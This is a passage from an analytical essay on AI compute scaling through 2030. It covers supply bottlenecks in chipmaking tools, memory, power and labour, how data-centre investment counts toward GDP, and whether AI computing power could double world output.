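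Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres of production space at its main site in Oberkochen. Staff moved into a new office building there in July 2026, four years after construction began, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026) reports that Frank Rohmund, the head of Zeiss's chip division, is confident that the company can meet demand. He and Fouquet could both be right, since Zeiss may be able to fill all of ASML's orders even if ASML cannot supply everything its own customers want.

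### Chip factories and memory

EUV machines also need clean rooms, the dust-free halls of chip factories. Dylan Patel considered clean rooms the tightest limit in 2026 and 2027, and expected EUV machines to be the tightest limit later in the decade. He said that when Google asked the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for more capacity for 2026, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10%.

AI companies used to get around such limits by taking over capacity that had served phones and personal computers. For advanced processors, there is less of that capacity left to take, since Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer. Chipmakers could also make AI chips in older factories, but those chips would perform much worse. In Patel's example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips answer users' requests about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, even though both use a similar manufacturing process. He attributes most of the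 improvement to faster connections and better system design, some of which can't be reproduced on older technology.

Memory is in short supply because its makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for three to four years. When AI demand rose sharply, they had no room for more machines, and the factories they have since started will not add much before late 2027 or 2028. AI chips also use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM to move data faster but yields only a quarter to a third as much storage per wafer as ordinary DRAM.

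By March, DRAM prices had tripled in a year, and memory accounted for about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending. Higher prices free up some supply by driving away other buyers. SemiAnalysis expected smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026. Consumer devices still used more than half of all memory.

Memory makers are now investing heavily. ASML expects its equipment sales to them to rise by about 75% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Still, Fouquet said the leading chipmakers expect demand for their products to exceed supply through at least 2028, and have long-term customer commitments to support this view. Lee and Greenbaum expect new capacity to bring memory prices back to normal eventually, as it has after earlier shortages.

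### Electricity

Electricity supply is easier to expand than chip production because there are many ways to generate power. The most efficient gas plants use large turbines that only three companies make. Dwarkesh Patel recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three could together make 60 gigawatts of turbines a year for all customers. He also said Musk had told him that orders for one kind of turbine blade stretched beyond 2030. Dylan Patel expects 90–100 gigawatts of servers in 2029, which would need at least 110–130 gigawatts of power.

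Dylan Patel nevertheless expects other sources to make up the difference. Data centres can run on converted aircraft engines, truck and ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment, which have hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres. He expects about half of the data centre capacity added near the end of the decade to use power generated on site, which avoids the long wait for a grid connection.

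These alternatives cost more, but buyers can afford them. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and some alternatives cost $3,500. For 1.25 gigawatts of power, the difference is $2.5 billion, or about 4% of the project's total cost.

The existing grid could also supply more power. Utilities build it to meet demand on the hottest days, so much of it sits idle for most of the year. Patel estimates that data centres could use another 20% of America's roughly 1,000 gigawatts if there were enough batteries and backup plants to cover peak demand, though he warns that the necessary rules would not be easy to put in place.

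Even so, the longer trends would require far more construction. From 2027 to 2030, the 70% path would add about 540 gigawatts of servers, needing roughly 670 gigawatts of power, about two-thirds of the American grid. The doubling path would require 600 gigawatts in 2030 alone.

Construction workers would also be scarce. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that ratio, building 251 gigawatts in a year would take about a million workers. Patel called labour a "humongous constraint" and expects companies to respond by building larger sections of data centres in Asian factories and shipping them to the site.

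### Permits and local opposition

In March, Patel thought that permits would not stop the build-out, because developers could avoid much of the red tape by going to Texas. But in late summer he told Dwarkesh Patel that Texas was "holding moratoriums", that New York was banning data centres and that Ohio was trying to make developers pay the property tax of everyone within a certain distance. These were passing remarks, and he did not estimate how many projects the measures would stop.

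Developers can move to another state or country. More than 70% of AI data centres are in the United States, but Dylan Patel said that Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India were also building much faster than before. Moving takes time, though, because developers have to find land and power again.

Musk has proposed putting data centres in orbit, where they would need no local permits and sunlight would provide almost free power. Patel doubts this will happen on a large scale before 2030. About 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need to be removed or reseated after installation, which is hard to do in space, and testing and launching the chips could take up six months of their five-year working life. Orbital data centres would also need the same scarce chips as those on the ground.

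### How much of the money buys computing power

Spending can stay on trend during a shortage even if construction falls behind, because the shortage can raise prices. Spending equals the number of gigawatts built multiplied by the price per gigawatt, while the computing power it buys equals the number of gigawatts multiplied by the chips' computing power per gigawatt.

Suppose spending grows by 70% in 2028, while the gigawatts added rise from 50 to 70, as Dylan Patel estimates. That is 40% more gigawatts, so each must cost 1.7 / 1.4 = 1.21 times as much. Suppose also that new chips do a third more work per watt, the yearly improvement implied by OpenAI's growth in electrical power and computing power.

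| Change in one year | Enough supply | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | × 1.70 | × 1.70 |
| Price per gigawatt | × 1.00 | × 1.21 |
| Gigawatts added | × 1.70 | × 1.40 |
| Work per watt | × 1.33 | × 1.33 |
| Computing power added | × 2.27 | × 1.87 |

In the shortage, a dollar still buys 10% more computing power than the year before, but without one it would buy 33% more. Not every rise in the price per gigawatt is inflation, since a better chip can reasonably cost more. If chips improved faster than a third a year, computing power would grow faster in both columns. (Researchers also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given task, which comes on top of this.)

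Higher memory prices alone could cause a price increase of 21%. If memory now makes up 30% of a bill and its price has tripled, the same order would have cost 80% as much before the increase, so memory would have raised the whole bill by 25%. That is an upper estimate, because large buyers often have contracts at older prices.

If the number of gigawatts only matches Patel's extended figures, the price per gigawatt would have to rise to about 2.2 times its 2026 level by 2030 for spending to stay on the 70% path, and to more than four times that level for the doubling path. In either case, spending would match the forecast but buy less computing power than people usually infer from it.

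Rents for computing power are already rising. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that SpaceX has charged Anthropic and Google $25–40 million a year per megawatt for capacity that was ready to use, well above the usual $10–15 million. He expects most capacity to rent for less than $20 million at the end of 2027, because customers usually sign before construction begins. Memory makers raise prices quickly, while TSMC raises them slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML has also agreed new prices with its main customers, and that these prices will take full effect from 2028.

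### Will high returns bring in more supply?

Dwarkesh Patel finds it hard to believe that such a shortage could last. The factories cost so little compared with what AI could earn that he would expect someone to pay for more mirrors. He used a language model to estimate from SemiAnalysis's data that the machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips every year cost $3–4 billion, and raised this to $6 billion to include the buildings. Over five years, the first gigawatt made would earn for five years, the second for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, that is $1.5 trillion of revenue. Even if half of it goes to others, the rest is more than 100 times the cost of the factory.

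Dwarkesh Patel's ratio leaves out most of the costs. Five gigawatts of data centres would cost about $290–365 billion on the figures above, so $1.5 trillion would be four or five times the investment. That is still an excellent return, but it depends on revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of about $131 billion, spread over the 10–12 gigawatts they expect to have at the end of 2026, comes to $11–13 billion per gigawatt. The labs use much of that capacity for research, and Anthropic has earned up to $50 billion per gigawatt on the part that serves customers. Patel's figure is twice that, and he assumes that the whole gigawatt serves customers.

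Dylan Patel agrees that high returns will bring in supply but expects it to take years. An AI lab may know how much computing power it wants, but each company further down the supply chain trusts the forecast a little less and builds a little less. The companies that make chipmaking machines and the mirrors inside them hear of the demand last and take the longest to expand. Suppliers also have reason to be cautious, because AI companies receive the revenue while a supplier that overbuilds is left with idle factories, as memory makers were in 2023.

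Prices have done little to correct this. Dylan Patel thought anyone who could buy an EUV machine for $400 million should hold it and resell it for more than $1 billion. If he is right, ASML has been charging far less than its customers would pay, and its suppliers have had less reason to expand.

He doubted that anyone would soon offer Zeiss $10 billion to speed things up, partly because every other supplier would need similar help. But by the end of 2025, ASML had already lent Zeiss €1.91 billion and paid it another €1.19 billion in advance, according to *Zeiss расширяет производство сложнейшей оптики, без которой невозможен выпуск 2-нанометровых чипов*. ASML also plans to cut a machine's assembly time from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16.

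So far, suppliers are responding more quickly than Patel expected in March but more slowly than spending is growing. ASML plans to increase its output of EUV machines by about 48% in 2026 and 30% in each of the next two years. Chip production can grow faster than machine output because newer machines are faster and add to those already installed, but 30% is still far below the 70% growth in spending.

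### Growth after 2028

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that compute can keep growing on trend until 2030. It projects that the total capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year, provided investment keeps rising, and finds no single convincing reason for the trend to stop. But it lists shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

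Dylan Patel's later estimates imply a slowdown from 2028. If the gigawatts added each year rise from 70 to 95 in 2029 and 115 in 2030, and chips do a third more work per watt each year, the computing power added will grow about 1.8-fold in 2029 and 1.6-fold in 2030, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Much better chips could close the gap, and so could China, which Patel thinks might add as many as 50 gigawatts in 2029. But he estimated that most of those would power Chinese chips, equivalent to only about 20 gigawatts of American ones.

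Lee and Greenbaum expect bottlenecks mainly to delay construction, and workarounds such as on-site power plants to make it more expensive. A long delay could still reduce how much is built. If enough projects stall at once, they warn, investors may begin to doubt that the revenue will arrive in time, and companies may then cancel or shrink projects that suppliers could eventually have delivered.

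## How much does building data centres itself add to GDP?

Building a data centre adds to GDP before the centre starts operating, because construction counts as output. Enough construction could bring world GDP much closer to doubling, even if the finished data centres produced little of value.

### How investment enters GDP

Statisticians can calculate a country's GDP by adding up spending on finished goods and services:

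GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + (*X* − *M*)

Here *C* is household consumption, *I* is investment, *G* is government spending on goods and services, *X* is exports and *M* is imports. Servers, software and data-centre buildings all count as investment.

Statisticians subtract imports because the other terms already include them. If an American company buys a $50,000 server made entirely abroad, investment and imports both rise by $50,000, and American GDP stays the same. The purchase adds to the GDP of the countries that made the server.

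Once finished, a data centre adds to GDP through the services it sells. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), traces where these sales appear in GDP. A personal chatbot subscription counts as consumption, a lab's training run on rented computers counts as investment in research, and cloud computing sold to a foreign firm counts as an export. If a carmaker uses AI in its factory, the AI is a cost of making the car, so GDP includes it only in the value of the finished car.

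GDP counts an investment when a company spends the money, whether or not it ever pays off, as Columbia Business School points out. A data centre therefore adds just as much to GDP in the year it is built even if it later stands idle.

Growth depends on how much spending changes from one year to the next. Investment's contribution to growth in year *t* is roughly

(*I*ₜ − *I*ₜ₋₁) / GDPₜ₋₁

If a country spends $100 billion on data centres every year, that spending is part of its GDP every year but adds nothing to growth after the first. If spending rises to $150 billion, the increase adds $50 billion to that year's growth. If spending then falls back to $100 billion, the drop subtracts $50 billion from growth, although the country is still building as much as it did before the increase.

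JPMorgan expects growth in hyperscaler capex to slow from 86% in 2026 to 48% in 2027, according to HK01's *摩通：2027年美國GDP降到1.9% AI熱潮退坡但不熄火*. Because the 48% applies to a much larger base, the increase in dollars, and so the direct contribution to GDP growth, would be almost the same in both years. A fall in spending would reduce GDP growth even if it came after a record year. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that a 10% drop in AI investment would take about 0.1 percentage points off American growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*.

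### The share of American GDP

Spending on data-centre buildings, computers and networking equipment reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The study itself, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), gives about 1.5%, compared with an average of 0.7% from 2015 to 2022. AI accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of that share, and other computing accounts for the rest.

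No official series separates AI servers from office computers, so Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributed all spending above that trend to AI. It took spending on data-centre construction from census figures and estimated spending on networking equipment from manufacturers' sales.

A rise of 0.7 percentage points since the boom began in 2023 is about a quarter of a point a year. That figure includes imported equipment and isn't adjusted for price changes. Spending on computers has grown faster in official inflation-adjusted figures, because statisticians count a more powerful chip as more output.

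### Did AI investment make up most of American growth?

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). This investment was only 4% of GDP, but GDP grew at an average annual rate of 1.6% in that period, so the investment's contribution of about 1.5 percentage points made up nearly all of the growth.

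Furman's figure counts imported equipment as if Americans had made it. Three later estimates show how much the result changes once imports are subtracted.

| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | Over 1 percentage point | 0.3 points |
| Federal Reserve economists | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points (56% of growth) | 0.73 points (35% of growth) |
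| James Knightley, ING | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

Carpinelli and colleagues find net contributions to GDP growth of 0.6 percentage points in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 in the third. They report an average of about 20% of growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15%. American consumer spending contributed 1.7 and 2.4 points in those quarters.

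The second row uses the method from *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), which adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%.

All three estimates probably still attribute too much to AI, because they include software. American companies spend about three times as much on software as on computers, and much of that software has nothing to do with AI. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley assumes AI explains most of the recent increase, but suspects this makes his result somewhat too high. He settles on AI contributing "around a third" of growth. The power facilities in the Federal Reserve estimate also include equipment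 that serves ordinary factories.

Other economists' estimates vary widely. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo. Capital Economics estimates that it added about 0.3 percentage points in 2025 and expects roughly the same in 2026. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo credits it with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

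The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, published the latest official figures in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). They show annual growth of 4.3% in the third quarter, with higher investment and consumer spending and a further rise in imports. The economist James Hamilton, writing about the agency's first estimate in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), called AI investment a big contributor but its net effect "more modest" because so much of the equipment was imported.

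AI investment has therefore been an important part of American growth, but it accounts for most of that growth only if you count imports.

### What else the workers and money would have produced

Subtracting imports still doesn't show how much smaller the economy would be without the boom. The electricians who wire a data centre would mostly have had other work, and lenders would have financed other projects. Furman acknowledged this in 2025, reasoning that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of AI's contribution.

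In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) has since used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy, to estimate that the build-out alone has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. This is the total effect on the level of GDP so far, not a yearly contribution to growth. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend more, doubles the estimate to 0.6%.

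The effect is small mainly because most of the equipment is imported. The boom also came when nearly everyone who wanted a job had one and inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target. In such an economy, the central bank raises interest rates to keep extra spending from pushing up prices, so people build fewer houses. Furman cautions that this is only one model. It measures only the effects of spending, not any productivity gains from AI.

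Other data are consistent with some displacement. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its sixth fall in seven quarters. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) cites high mortgage rates as the reason, while Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) attributes the fall to data centres squeezing out home building. Both explanations could be right, since heavy borrowing for data centres can raise mortgage rates. But houses had also become less affordable after the pandemic.

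Knightley finds that business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026. He thinks technology spending displaced some of this investment, although construction of chip factories also fell as a government subsidy programme wound down. Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that prices have risen for memory chips and other inputs to data centres. When supply is this tight, purchases by one buyer often leave less for others.

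### Nvidia's missing income

Official statistics may also understate AI's contribution. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that they leave out most of the value Nvidia creates in the United States, and that US GDP growth over the previous year was therefore about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported.

Nvidia is a "fabless" chipmaker, meaning it designs chips but owns no factories. It pays companies such as TSMC to make the chips and sells them, while they are still abroad, to foreign server makers. The server makers build the chips into servers, which they sell to American data centres.

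In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000. The server maker then charges an American buyer $50,000. Nvidia adds $30,000 of value in the United States, but American GDP includes none of it.

| | Correct accounting | What the statistics record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
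| Effect on American GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, so statisticians subtract it along with the foreign companies' share. To balance this, they would have to record the $30,000 as an export. But the chip never leaves an American port, so customs has no record of a sale. TSMC doesn't pay Nvidia for its designs, so no export of intellectual property appears either. iPhones sold in the United States don't have this problem, because Apple imports them at the price it pays the manufacturer and adds its markup when it sells them.

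The Bureau of Economic Analysis told Epoch AI that it lacks the data to record such sales. International guidelines call for counting them as exports, but the agency decided in 2014 not to do so. Critics had also objected that counting goods made overseas as American exports would undermine efforts to promote manufacturing at home.

In theory, total income should equal total spending, and the income measure includes Nvidia's profits. The income measure grew by 4.4% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as the 4.3% growth in GDP. But this comparison is inconclusive because the income measure has larger errors, such as missing income that people hide from the tax authorities.

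Epoch AI calculates that if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, the statistics will understate American GDP growth by almost two percentage points by the end of 2028. This projection assumes that the boom in chip spending will continue, which is itself in doubt. If chip spending levelled off, Nvidia's profits would probably stop rising, and the statistics would then understate the level of GDP but not its growth rate.

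Taiwan's statisticians follow the international guidelines and count only what Nvidia pays Taiwanese companies, so Nvidia's markup is missing from both US and Taiwanese GDP. This lowers measured world GDP, whereas most errors in recording trade only move output from one country's accounts to another's.

The amount is still small on a world scale. Nvidia earned about $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026, roughly 0.1% of world GDP. Even an error of two percentage points in measured American growth would change measured world growth by only about half a point. Correcting it would make the figures more accurate without raising actual output.

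### The most that construction could add to world GDP

Imports don't need to be subtracted when calculating world GDP, because every server counts towards the GDP of the country that makes it. The full price of a data centre, including Nvidia's markup, can therefore be included in an upper bound on what building data centres adds to world GDP.

If AI spending grows by 70% a year, from $0.8 trillion in 2026 to $6.7 trillion in 2030, and displaces nothing else, the increase of $5.9 trillion would equal 4.7% of 2026 world GDP. Spread over four years, it would raise annual GDP growth by a little over one percentage point. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) also mentions $6.7 trillion for data centres, but as the total needed by 2030, not spending in a single year.

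| Year | AI spending | Increase from the year before | Most it could add to world growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.4 trillion | $0.6 trillion | 0.4 points |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $1.0 trillion | 0.7 points |
| 2029 | $3.9 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 1.2 points |
| 2030 | $6.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 1.9 points |

If the rest of the world economy contributed its usual 3 percentage points, total growth would average about 4% a year, and output would double in 17 or 18 years. Growth would be just under 5% even in 2030, but doubling by 2033 requires 10.4% a year from 2027. If spending stayed at its 2030 level of $6.7 trillion, construction would add nothing to growth in 2031.

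The actual effect would almost certainly be smaller, because most of the workers, factories and savings would come from other uses. If half the effect were lost in this way, as Furman roughly guessed for the United States in 2025, construction would add about half a percentage point a year. Some of the spending would also pay for higher prices, which do not raise real GDP.

If spending kept growing by 70% a year until 2033, it would reach $33 trillion, an increase equal to about a quarter of world GDP in 2026. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would add 23% over the same seven years. Together, the two increases would provide slightly less than half of the extra output needed to double world GDP, even on the impossible assumption that $33 trillion of construction displaced nothing else.

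In *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), the World Bank also expects investment to provide most of AI's boost to growth in the near term, but productivity to matter more later. For world GDP to double by the early 2030s, most of the extra output would have to come from the work the finished data centres do.

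## How much output could the computing power produce?

The effect of the finished data centres depends on whether AI works like another kind of machine or like additional people. Economists compare such cases with a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from the labour, capital and technology it uses. A common one is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* measures how well the economy uses both. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling only one raises output by less, because the same number of tailors can't make twice as many shirts with twice as many sewing machines. Doubling capital alone raises output by 32% (2^0.4 = 1.32), and doubling labour alone raises it by 52% (2^0.6 = 1.52). In a competitive economy, the exponents match the shares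 of income that go to capital owners and workers, here 40% and 60%.

### Computing power as ordinary capital

If AI spending grows by 70% a year, it will total about $46 trillion from 2026 to 2032. Doubling world GDP by 2033 would require another $128 trillion of annual output, based on the IMF's October figure, so each dollar of that spending would have to produce about $2.80 of output a year. If the rest of the economy grew by its usual 3% a year, each dollar would still have to produce about $2.15.

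Ordinary capital produces much less. The world invests about a quarter of its GDP. If 5% of capital wears out each year and the economy grows by 3%, the capital stock settles at 0.25 / (0.05 + 0.03), or about three times yearly output. That would be roughly $400 trillion today. With capital receiving 40% of output, an average dollar of capital produces about 13 cents a year, including the 5 cents needed to replace what wears out.

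In the production function, another $46 trillion would increase the world's capital by 11.5% but its output by only 4.5%. Doubling output with capital alone would take 5.7 times as much capital as the world has now.

AI labs already get more from their computing power than this. The table compares their revenue per gigawatt with the $58–73 billion it costs to build one.

| | Yearly output or revenue per dollar invested |
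|---|---|
| Average capital worldwide | $0.13 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, all their capacity | $0.15–0.22 |
| Revenue a data centre needs for a 10% return | $0.25 |
| Anthropic, best reported figure, only capacity serving customers | $0.68–0.86 |
| Needed to add one world GDP by 2033 | $2.80 |

Anthropic's best figure, $50 billion a year per gigawatt, is four to five times the $10–13 billion rent that Dwarkesh Patel gave in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, but it is still less than a third of the $2.80 that a doubling would require. The figure also comes from the customers most willing to pay, at a time when computing power is scarce.

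If chips improve enough that a dollar keeps buying 30% more computing power each year, the $46 trillion will buy as much as $170 trillion would at 2026 prices. If that computing power earned as much per unit as the labs' total capacity does now, it would bring in $25–38 trillion a year, between a fifth and a third of the target. This estimate is generous, because buildings and power plants don't improve as chips do. To reach the target, computing power treated as capital would have to become several times more valuable per operation while its supply grew enormously.

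### Computing power as extra workers

The argument for a doubling is stronger if AI can do the work of people, because labour has the larger exponent and a computer can run many AI workers. With other capital unchanged, output would double if labour rose to 2^(1/0.6) = 3.2 times its present level. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so AI would have to do the work of another 7.8 billion. If ordinary growth continued until 2033, AI would need to do the work of about 4.5 billion.

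An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing the errors. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped on AI chips through 2027 could support 33–171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models, which anyone can download and run.

Jason Li, who wrote the report, counted memory because each agent needs room for its own record of the task so far, even when many agents share one copy of a model. He combined the supply of high-bandwidth memory with tests of how many requests chips can serve and the cost of running an agent for an hour. The amount of memory is uncertain because Epoch AI's sales data combine two popular Nvidia chips, the H100 and the H200, and the H200 has 76% more memory.

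An agent can work all 168 hours of a week, as much as 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. If it also replaces those people perfectly, the production function gives these results:

| Agents running at once | Equivalent full-time workers | Increase in world labour | Increase in world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 140 million | 4% | 2% |
| 171 million | 720 million | 20% | 12% |
| 1.86 billion | 7.8 billion | 217% | 100% |

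These figures count every agent as an average worker worldwide, but frontier models mostly do office work in rich countries, where people produce much more. If workers receive 60% of output, the average American worker earns five to six times as much as the average worker worldwide. If each agent were as productive as the average American worker, world output would rise by 13–58% across Epoch AI's range. But Americans are more productive partly because they have better equipment and infrastructure, which extra agents would have to share.

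Epoch AI said the build-out could support more AI agents than the US has workers. The US has about 160 million workers, so for frontier models this is true only near the top of the range. The "billions" of agents possible with efficient open models would be enough to double output by themselves, if those models could replace people as well as frontier models can. Nobody has shown that either kind of model can replace people across the whole economy.

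If agents could replace people perfectly, their number might grow fast enough to double world GDP by the early 2030s. From 33–171 million agents at the end of 2027, capacity would reach 1.86 billion between early 2030 and autumn 2031 if it tripled each year, or between mid-2031 and late 2033 if it doubled each year. Both cases require all the memory to be used for running agents, but training and research now take most of Anthropic's computing power.

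About 100 gigawatts of computing capacity should be running at the end of 2027, if Dylan Patel's forecasts are right. At the rent that Dwarkesh Patel gave, an AI agent would cost between $6,000 and $39,000 a year, or about $0.70–4.50 an hour, compared with the average worker's earnings of around $10 an hour worldwide.

### Other ways to count AI workers

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts the number at only 6.8 million. It argues that these digital employees could write as much code and as many documents as 68–680 million people, because they write 10 to 100 times as fast. It predicts little or no speed advantage at clicking through desktop software. Early in 2026, the best agent completed about as many tasks as people did on OSWorld, a test of this kind of work, but agents took 1.4–2.7 times as many steps. Much of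 the difference between counts of AI workers therefore comes from assumptions about speed, which varies greatly between tasks.

A third method compares chips with brains. Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, about as many as one H100. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, which would match 20 million brains by that measure. If the world's stock triples in 2026 and again in 2027, it will match 180 million brains, close to the top of Epoch AI's range. The agreement may be a coincidence, since estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude.

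Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, doubts that AI will soon use computing power more productively than people use their brains. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he writes, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at multi-step work such as researching a report. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks that human brains do well.

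Revenue gives some support to this view. Erdil estimated that in 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent, roughly world output per person. That amount had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT, although the models had improved much. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it is now about $12,000, based on their combined run rate of $131 billion and about 11 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. So the labs have increased their revenue mainly by using more chips. If each H100 equivalent earned $12,000 a year, doubling world GDP would take more than 10 billion of them, over 500 times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

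However, capacity for running agents is growing faster than the number of H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity is the modelled number of requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens (word fragments) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). This work depends more on memory and the connections between chips than simple arithmetic does. By this measure, an Nvidia GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of an H200.

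This growth will probably slow. Nvidia's next generation offers only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, and the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. The index also measures potential performance, and when Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 handled only about half the work predicted.

### The falling price of a given ability

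Efficiency gains could make the amount of AI work grow much faster than spending. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each point in time. They used five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. They counted the tokens each model used, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many.

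In early 2025, an OpenAI model scored about 81% on a doctoral-level science test at $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 a question, 725 times less. By comparison, the price of computing fell about 1.5-fold a year from 1940 to 2001, and the price of DNA sequencing fell about 1.8-fold a year from 2001 to 2025.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. OpenAI, which sells the Luna model, claims that Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at 6% of the cost per task, which would be a 17-fold fall.

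Suppose spending on AI work grows by 70% a year while the price of work of the same quality falls 13-fold a year. Buyers would then get 1.7 × 13 = 22 times as much of that work as the year before, or 13 times as much if spending didn't grow. Multiplying the 13-fold fall by the growth in computing power, rather than spending, would count better chips twice, because they are one reason the price falls. At 22-fold annual growth, 33 million agents at the end of 2027 would become 1.86 billion in about 16 months, provided agents of the same quality were still good enough.

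The price falls more slowly for older abilities. It drops by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score and by 32% a quarter two years later, which is still a nearly fivefold drop each year. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits rather than cheaper production.

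Companies also don't switch every time a cheaper model appears, so they save less than these figures imply. Some developers train their models specifically for well-known tests, so a high score may overstate how useful a model is at work.

### Why cheaper old abilities are not new ones

The price of answering science questions can fall 725-fold without bringing AI any closer to running a building project. Running a million cheap copies of a model doesn't help if no model can do the job. More copies are most useful when there is plenty of work the model can already do, but the value of extra work falls as companies get more of it. A firm might pay well for one thorough check of its accounts, a little for a second and nothing for a hundredth.

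New abilities are also becoming more expensive to develop. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on difficult tests depended on models that cost more to run. Epoch AI expects that if computing power runs short, access to the most capable models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller, cheaper ones.

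Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has found evidence that new abilities can still be affordable. It measured how quickly the length of task that AI could complete was growing, counting a success only if the model cost less than a set fraction of what a person would. That length doubled about every three months, even at the strictest cost limits. The study's author warns that AI may succeed mostly at the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the models look more affordable than they are on typical work.

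Falling prices also make it harder for labs to earn the revenue that pays for new data centres. Prices are falling 13-fold a year, so a lab's income from an existing ability shrinks unless customers buy 13 times as much of it each year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that a lab can't easily make large profits from a lead that competitors soon erase. Labs therefore depend on developing new abilities that customers will pay more for, though the prices of those will fall just as quickly.

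### From Nvidia's revenue to the world's wages

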